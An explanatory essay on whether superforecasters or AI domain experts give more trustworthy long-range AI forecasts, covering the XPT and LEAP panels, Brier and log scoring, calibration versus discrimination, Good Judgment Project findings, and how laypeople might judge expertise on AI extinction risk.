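# Superforecasters versus domain experts on the long-range future of AI: can forecasting skill be told from speculation?

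## Superforecasters, domain experts and how forecasts are scored

People who want a probability for what artificial intelligence (AI) will do over the coming decades usually turn either to AI experts or to superforecasters, who have forecast well on other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts on global dangers estimated threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. People making decisions now can't wait until 2100 to learn which group was closer, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody could score the forecasts. The question is whether any earlier evidence could show which group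 to believe, or whether both are guessing.

### The two groups and the speculator

A superforecaster is someone recognised by tournament organisers for sustained top accuracy on scored questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators first used the name for the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Good Judgment Inc now certifies a small number more from its own open tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters' track records consist mostly of forecasts about geopolitics and economics, made about two years or less ahead and scored against known outcomes.

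A domain expert has professional knowledge of a question's subject, whatever their forecasting record. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, two analysts sorted XPT applicants by publications and work history, and a third person helped settle their disagreements. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel of that name (LEAP), a larger group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer monthly questions about AI. The labels can overlap. Peter McCluskey, who entered the XPT as a superforecaster, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met there.

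An unfounded speculator is someone whose stated probabilities carry no information about outcomes beyond what a simple base rate gives. The term applies regardless of manner or credentials, so it can describe a professor, or a certified superforecaster working on a subject where their usual habits no longer help.

A base rate is the frequency of an event in some set of past cases, called the reference class. For some dangers, the class is easy to find. In a post about the XPT, the blog Astral Codex Ten put the historical rate of severe natural plagues at about 25% a century, or roughly 20% between now and 2100, which a forecaster might then lower because medicine has improved. Often, though, the estimate depends largely on which class the forecaster chooses. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025, which suggests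 a rate of one in 25 years. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, rejected that figure because the problems are much older than the prize. He estimated that they had been around for about 100 years on average, which implies much slower progress. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, so a forecaster has to use a class of other events. McCluskey recalled that sceptics in the XPT used technologies such as the internet, whose effect on economic growth had fallen short of predictions.

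Two forecasters can be distinguished if obtainable evidence would favour one's probabilities over the other's. Evidence favours whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity would reach 2100 without an extinction caused by AI was 99.62%, and the experts' was 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03, which is very weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten also argued that survival would hardly bear on who had been right. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but that evidence is not obtainable in any useful sense.

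### When a question resolves

Forecasting questions are resolved by criteria their writers fix in advance, and these can matter as much as the event itself. LEAP's organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. "Substantially assist" meant that five specialist mathematicians would agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. "Solve" meant that the Clay institute had accepted the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland noticed that a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025 to count for 2027, so he gave that date 2%. He gave 2030 a 40% probability, about double the medians of the panel's experts (20.4%) and superforecasters (20.5%).

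On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Specialists certified it the next day in the proof-checking language Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Clay's two-year waiting period has not yet passed, and the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Forecasts are scored on the question as written, so Mayland's 2% for 2027 will probably score very well, even though the proof came a year early. Someone who had said 60% because of a sound hunch about machine mathematics would score badly. Clay's confirmation is not certain even by 2030, since the institute took seven years to confirm that the published proof of the Poincaré conjecture,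 the only problem solved earlier, had met its conditions.

### The Brier score and the log score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a weather forecast. The score now named after him is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some researchers double the figure, so that it runs from 0 to 2.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Its best value is also zero, and worse forecasts score further below zero.

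Here is an invented forecaster on three invented questions, with natural logarithms:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI model pass a given benchmark score this year? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Will a given AI bill become law? | 30% | No | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Will a given company delay its next model? | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| Average | | | 0.247 | −0.690 |

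Answering 50% all three times would have given an average Brier score of 0.25 and an average log score of −0.693. This person made two decent forecasts and one bad miss, and scored almost the same overall.

The forecaster's total log score is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities they gave to the three actual outcomes, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.126. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that, if the events are independent, ranking people by log score is the same as ranking them by the probability they gave to everything that happened. The coin's product is 0.125. The ratio is 1.008, so on this evidence the forecaster and the coin are barely distinguishable.

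The Brier and log scores treat confident errors differently. If the third forecast had been 1%, the average Brier score would have worsened to 0.360 and the average log score to −1.69. At 0.1%, they would have been 0.366 and −2.46. At zero, the average Brier score would have been only 0.367, but the average log score would have been minus infinity and would have stayed there however good later forecasts were. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended log-based scoring for tournaments about human extinction, where many of the answers lie far below 1%. If the true chance of a disaster is 3%, a person who says 0.38% instead does worse on the Brier scale by less than a thousandth of a point on average. Seismologists have the same problem with rare earthquakes, though *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*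 (2021) allows that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes the index used on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of human and machine forecasters. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Ordinary people average 62.8 and the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, still well short of perfect. A person who put 68.9% on the correct side of every question would match the typical superforecaster, with a Brier score of about 0.10.

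### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

A score is of little use if people can improve it by misreporting what they think. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Both scores are strictly proper.

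For the Brier score, let a forecaster believe the probability is p and report q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability. The first is the extra penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

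The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p, and negative when q is above p. Forecasters therefore again maximize their expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Other plausible scoring rules do not reliably reward honesty. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, our forecaster with a 70% belief would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting it honestly and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Counting right and wrong calls works a little better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it considers only which side of the 50% threshold a forecast falls on, so 51% scores the same as 99%.

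The proof does not hold for extinction, because it assumes that the forecaster will be there to be scored whether or not the event happens. If forecasts are scored only if people survive, the expected penalty falls to (1 − p)q², and the best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes. Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised this worry about the XPT. According to the blog's reply, the organisers had tied most of the prize money to other things, including persuasive arguments, nearer events and predictions of what other participants would say.

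Some scholars also object to proper scoring in this field because underestimating an existential risk is a far worse mistake than overestimating it, and they want the rule to penalize underestimates more. Karger and colleagues would instead keep the forecasts unbiased and let policymakers weigh the two kinds of error afterwards, because a skewed rule would mix accuracy with advocacy and damage the forecasters' credibility. That seems right for the purpose here, because if a group's 3% already included a margin for caution, no outcome could show whether the group had judged the risk well.

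### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good at calibration, discrimination or both. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

Suppose two forecasters, Ames and Brandt, answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 turn out yes. Ames answers 30% to every question, which makes him perfectly calibrated but gives him no discrimination. Brandt gives 95% to each of the 30 events that happen and 60% to each of the 70 that don't. He separates the two groups perfectly but is very badly calibrated, because the events he gives 60% never happen.

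Ames has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25, and the better log score. Yet Brandt plainly knows more, since Ames knows only the overall rate. Anyone who had watched Brandt for a while could read "60%" as "no" and forecast extremely well, but no reinterpretation would improve Ames's forecasts. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) sets out the general result that the expected value of any strictly proper score splits into parts, one of which is the penalty for imperfect calibration. Brandt's whole penalty comes from poor calibration, while Ames's comes entirely from failing to tell the questions apart.

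Ames also fits the definition of an unfounded speculator exactly, so good calibration alone does not rule out unfounded speculation. A measure of discrimination alone would not be enough either. If Brandt halved every forecast, their order would stay the same, and so would any score based only on order. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes the point formally: measures of discrimination are not proper, so they give forecasters no reason to report honest probabilities. The size of the number matters in a claim such as "3% by 2100", so skill at ranking would not be enough to support it.

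### Three kinds of question about AI

Long-range questions about AI differ a good deal in how soon, and how cleanly, anyone can score them.

The most readily available forecasts to score concern capability milestones, such as a benchmark score or a solved problem, and many resolve within months. In April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Larger milestones are harder to resolve clearly. In the same survey, artificial general intelligence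 (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work, counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has. The XPT left that decision to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Forecasts of broad social effects, such as growth, jobs and energy use, take longer to score. The median LEAP expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity and assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030. It should be possible to score these forecasts from statistics and surveys soon after that date, though with some disagreement about what counts as assistance. AI's effect on growth is harder to score because national accounts record how much an economy grew but not how much of that growth was due to AI. LEAP also asks where AI will rank by 2040 on a scale that runs through credit cards and electricity to the rise of humans. That forecast is harder still to score because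 someone will have to judge the answer.

The last kind of question concerns catastrophe or extinction. The XPT defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Organisers can score these questions when they close. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved when the institute published its first accuracy results, and the next batch, which includes several on global risks, is due in 2030. But the scores will provide very little information. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and the median AI expert gave 0.35%, so if none happens by then, their Brier scores will differ by about 0.00001.

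## How forecasting skill is told apart from luck

Most of what psychologists know about forecasting skill comes from two projects led by Philip Tetlock, which collected many thousands of scored forecasts.

### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a study that ran for almost 20 years. He tracked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher, and that the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give the total as about 28,000 predictions, while Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives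 it as 82,361. The larger figure probably comes from counting each of the three ratings as a separate forecast.

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with simple baselines. One, the "dart-throwing chimp", gave every outcome an equal chance. Another always predicted more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than the first and slightly worse than the second, and formal statistical models did best. Experience didn't help, and the experts forecast about as well outside their fields as inside them. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than any of them, which Collins says commentators rarely mention.

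Popular accounts often turned these findings into a claim that experts know nothing about the future. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject that reading and say that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that the study tested experts on controversial questions and left out the core findings their fields agree on. He also thought the answer options made random guessing (the "chimp") look too good, because they excluded absurd predictions such as growth of a million per cent.

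The study also included no talented amateurs. Its "dilettantes", who did about as well as the specialists, were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own fields. Gavin Leech makes this point in the discussion under *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research.

Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehogs" and "foxes", after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to many subjects and often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources and are much less sure of themselves. The foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better than the simple rule, while the hedgehogs did much worse than both. Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock used the odds that experts had stated beforehand to calculate how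 much each surprise should have changed their beliefs. Foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%.

But a hedgehog with a bad score was not necessarily ignorant. When Tetlock averaged the forecasts within each camp, the two averages were about equally accurate. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Averaging cancelled many of the hedgehogs' extreme errors and left real information, so many hedgehogs were probably badly calibrated rather than speculating without basis. Because averaging alone can improve accuracy this much, it is unfair to compare one group's average with another group's individuals.

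In one exercise, the foxes assigned too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock had taken the question of whether Canada would break up and split it into many such scenarios. The experts' probabilities should have totalled 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to total 1, they forecast no better than the hedgehogs.

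### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA started a contest between five university-based groups to forecast world events, which ran until 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts until they closed. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, and to work alone or in groups, so the project was also an experiment.

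After the first year, the organisers took the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental conditions and put these 60, the first superforecasters, into elite teams of 12. The paper calls them the top 2%, though 60 is closer to 3% of the 2,246 starting participants. Because the organisers chose within conditions, someone in a weak condition could have made the list with a worse score than someone who missed it in a strong one.

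The superforecasters had earned the title on at most 85 questions, few enough that luck can still matter a great deal.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that every event in a long series has a true probability of 70% and that the events are independent. Forecaster A always says 70% and forecaster B always says 60%. If an event happens, B's Brier score is 0.16 and A's is 0.09, so B does worse by 0.07. If it doesn't happen, B's score is 0.36 and A's is 0.49, so B does better by 0.13. On average B is worse by

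0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The standard deviation of that difference on a single question is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is nine times A's average advantage. Over n questions, the standard deviation of the average difference shrinks to 0.092/√n. For A to come out ahead with 95% probability, the expected advantage has to be about 1.645 of these standard deviations:

0.01 = 1.645 × 0.092/√n, which gives n ≈ 230.

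The average volunteer answered 48 questions in the first year of the Good Judgment Project. A would beat B only about three times in four over that many questions, and would still lose or tie about one time in six over all 85.

Halving the gap between the two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed. If B said 50% instead of 60%, about 57 questions would be enough. If B said 65%, A would need more than 900.

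The better forecasting method can easily score worse on a single question. In September 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible score, the trained teams averaged 0.72, and untrained people working alone did a little better, at 0.66.

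Real tournaments are harder to interpret than the example. Events are often related, so five questions about one financial crisis provide less evidence than five about unrelated matters. Organisers also don't pick A in advance. They look for the best scores among thousands of people, some of whom will have been lucky. If 2,000 forecasters all had the same ability, 40 would still finish in the top 2%. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), identifying an elite properly requires thousands of forecasters to answer hundreds of questions over several years.

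### Persistence from year to year

The most convincing way to rule out luck is to see whether the same people do well again. If the first year's ranking had been pure luck, the 60 superforecasters would have fallen back to about average in the second year, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Forecasters who do well by luck in one year tend to fall back toward the average in the next. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign of this regression to the mean among superforecasters, who outperformed every other group by a wide margin. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters avoided it two years in a row. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected from luck alone, according to AI Impacts'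 *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which draws on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*.

Across all the forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. That is high for online volunteers, whose free time and interest must have varied a lot, but luck could still explain some of the differences in accuracy. At that correlation, someone two standard deviations better than average in one year should be only about 1.3 better in the next. Kokotajlo (2019), in a blog post accompanying the AI Impacts page, mentions some regression to the mean.

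The superforecasters as a group did not slip in the second year, most likely because the organisers had moved them to new teams. There they made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, and answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61. So the second-year scores are good evidence that the first-year scores were not mostly luck, but weaker evidence of how well the same 60 people would have forecast if the organisers had not moved them.

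Persistence might also reflect a habit that happened to suit the period, such as always expecting little to change. There is some evidence against this. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) compared the accuracy of 743 forecasters across regions, question formats and lengths of time, and found that people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others. Kokotajlo adds that IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, so a forecaster could not score well just by calling everything unlikely. But that choice also means the tournament hardly tested anyone on tail events, such as the one the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts disagree about.

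The superforecasters' advantage was also large when measured in time. According to AI Impacts, they were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. In a 2015 class published by Edge, Tetlock said that, on a curve that measures discrimination alone, superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as regular forecasters did 80 days ahead. He added that the tournament had not asked about anything much further away.

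### Selection, training, teams and aggregation

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues give average Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. The table shows the second-year scores, halved so that the worst possible score is 1.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
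| Regular teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Regular teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. It improved the scores of people who worked alone by about a tenth, and the benefit lasted all year. Working in teams helped more, especially shortly before a question closed, when members could share the latest news. The organisers had assigned training and teams largely at random, so the two methods probably caused these differences. However, training made little difference to people who already had teammates.

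The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret. In the first week they scored 0.075 better than trained regular teams, more than twice the improvement that training and teamwork together had produced. They were also about as accurate in a question's first week as people working alone were in its last. But the lead combines the effects of at least three things: the organisers had picked good forecasters, put them together, and given them a title that seems to have inspired much extra work. The organisers could have separated these effects by leaving a random half of the 60 in regular teams, but they did not. The 2015 paper on superforecasters concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created". The averages in the table also don't adjust for which questions people chose to answer, but the paper's main comparison does, and the superforecasters still led clearly.

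The project then combined individual forecasts into official ones. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the most successful method. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then "extremized" the result by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. It did this because several people may each reach 70% from different evidence, and anyone who had all the evidence would be more confident. For example, squaring the odds of a 70% forecast changes them from 7 to 3 to 49 to 9, or about 84%.

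This method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%, but some of that margin must be due to the people rather than the algorithm, because the project's forecasters included trained teams and superforecasters. AI Impacts notes that aggregation helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters little. One superforecaster beat the algorithm in the second year, and an expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed suspected that extremizing had succeeded by luck.

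Tetlock estimates that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the average of the crowd by about 10%, that prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes, beat those teams by about 20%, and that superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. These figures suggest that the best forecasters had an advantage that neither teamwork nor a market could provide. They don't show how much of that advantage came from selecting good forecasters and how much came from working in an elite team.

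### Superforecasters against experts

All this shows only that some people forecast better than other volunteers. The claim that they also forecast better than experts relies heavily on one number. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. Later accounts usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues. The study compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, and found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions.

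The final version of that study can't have been the source of the original claim. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, though they don't know what he had seen.

The study also compared analysts with a large pool of regular volunteers that included a few dozen superforecasters, so it did not test superforecasters against analysts. Both sides faced the same questions. The researchers picked the project's winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. This method gave the project a big advantage because it weighted people by past accuracy and extremized their combined forecast, while the analysts had only a market with apparently little trading. When the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the simple average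 of their forecasts did notably worse.

Leech and Yagudin conclude that better aggregation probably explains part of the 34.7%. That seems right, and aggregation may well explain most of it. Nobody has shown how the analysts would have done if the same algorithm had combined their forecasts.

Incentives also differed. The volunteers received a small payment for taking part, and leaderboards ranked their performance. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, noted that analysts may have used their market as a game or a break from work. A specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. If so, the analysts were professionals with secret information, but not necessarily domain experts on the questions they answered.

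Good Judgment has since offered an indirect comparison. In the tournament's fourth year, a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts the year before. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler call this the closest the available data can come to a direct test. It is still not very close to one, because the two comparisons used different questions and because failing to find a significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good.

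It is also uncertain how well the market represented what analysts knew. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 written intelligence reports with the market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five other analysts translated them into probabilities, and on that basis the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, questioned this result because the translators who were better forecasters themselves also produced more accurate translations, with a correlation of 0.98. The scores may therefore have reflected the translators' skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

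Leech and Yagudin searched for every study that compared forecasters with experts. They were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple models, but they found surprisingly few fair comparisons with experts. In some studies the experts had aims other than accuracy, and other studies had too few experts to produce a good average.

The best study in the review found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. This is the fairest design in the review because both groups benefit from averaging. The forecasters did about 3% better, a far smaller advantage than the famous 30%.

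IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* reports that internet users made better forecasts than an aggregate of epidemiologists during the Covid-19 pandemic. This comparison is evidence about expertise only if both groups answered the same questions, had similar reasons to try hard, and were large enough for averaging to help them equally. After reviewing the available studies, the article concludes that top forecasters seem slightly better than domain experts.

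Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to Leech and Yagudin that most of the research they cited did not include superforecasters, and that forecasters and experts do best when they work together. The first point is fair, but it also applies to the evidence people usually cite in the superforecasters' favour. Leech and Yagudin also suspected, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could help more in a complex field such as machine learning. For questions about AI, they suggested finding competent machine-learning professionals who are excited about forecasting, then choosing among them by their scores.

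## What counts as expertise about an AI future nobody has seen

Expertise may well help more in machine learning than it has in geopolitics, but that depends on what people in the field have had a chance to learn. Someone who has trained AI models for ten years has been able to learn from many training runs, but not from any extinctions.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started out disagreeing about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without being able to explain how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular, so that the cues a person notices have a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have practised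 there for a long time, with quick and clear feedback.

Experienced nurses on neonatal wards meet both conditions, because sick babies show signs and the nurses soon learn which babies got worse. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance, as poker does. But Kahneman and Klein thought that stock prices and distant political events offer almost no usable cues, so decades of practice teach forecasters little about them. Confidence doesn't distinguish these cases, because people who have learned nothing can feel just as sure.

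A machine-learning researcher predicting next year's benchmark scores comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Scores have tended to rise with computing power, and the researcher can check the last guess against each new model. People who never write their guesses down learn less from this feedback, because they can easily come to believe they expected whatever happened.

The same researcher estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100 meets neither condition. Nobody has seen which signs come before an extinction caused by AI, and nobody will get feedback in time to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often have skill at some parts of their work but not others, and don't notice where their skill ends.

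Superforecasters have had more explicit feedback than almost any researcher, but mostly on elections, wars and economies. When forecasting AI benchmarks, they can make up for some missing knowledge by extending published trends. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters are as badly placed as researchers to forecast extinction by 2100.

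Superforecasters might reply that they work from base rates and break questions into parts rather than rely on intuition. Kahneman and Klein themselves noted that simple rules often beat people where cues are weak, because a rule at least treats the cues consistently. The reply is fair, but somebody still has to choose the rule. For extinction, this means choosing a reference class, and nobody has had the feedback needed to learn which class is right.

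### How an outsider might choose between experts

A layperson who can't judge a question may still be able to tell which experts to trust on it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

Goldman thought novices could sometimes see who answered the other side's objections and who kept avoiding them, even if they couldn't follow the technical arguments. This test helps a little with AI risk, where much of the debate is public and in ordinary language, though it favours people who are good at debating.

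Agreement helps less, because experts agree so little about the risks of AI. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median answer in its latest survey was 10%, but a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a similar split in a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance of such an outcome before 2050 at between 60% and 80%, while others thought it was low and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

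Goldman added that agreement counts for more when experts reach their views independently. A guru's hundred followers add nothing to what the guru has said. Three professors at one university may have persuaded each other, so a novice should give their agreement less weight than that of three who have never met.

People with a doctorate or a job at a leading laboratory have shown that they understand current AI, and superforecasters have shown that they forecast other events well, but no credential exists for being right about extinction.

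It is easier to identify forecasters' interests than to judge how those interests affect their forecasts. The leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median LEAP expert expects much slower progress, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The executives need investors, which is a reason to discount their forecasts, but they have also seen models that outsiders haven't. Warnings can also serve a company if they make its products sound powerful. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

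People who study the risk have interests as well. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for its links to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey has been easy to fund, so its staff have little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents. A novice who knows someone's interests can tell which way their estimate may lean, but not how far.

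Goldman was more hopeful about track records. A novice who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Novices can check a predicted benchmark score in the same way, but not a prediction about extinction by 2100. Anyone who uses track records to choose between forecasters on extinction therefore has to assume that skill carries over from the questions that have resolved.

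### Who is the relevant expert?

Tetlock and Karger explain that LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. These people know quite different things. For AI to cause extinction, roughly, somebody has to build a system capable of it, people have to lose control of the system or misuse it, and everyone else has to fail to stop the damage. Researchers who build models know most about the first step. AI safety specialists, who study how systems come to pursue goals their makers didn't intend, know most about the second. Economists and historians of technology may know more about how quickly firms automate work and how societies have responded to earlier dangers.

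Suppose a model builder gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 5% and 25%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The product is 1%. A safety specialist who accepts the other two numbers but raises the middle one to 40% gets 8%. A historian who is impressed by how often people have contained new dangers, and so lowers the last number to 5%, gets 0.2%. The answers differ by a factor of 40, although each person might be an expert on the number they care most about and a layperson on the others. (The numbers are invented.)

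Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier laboratories.

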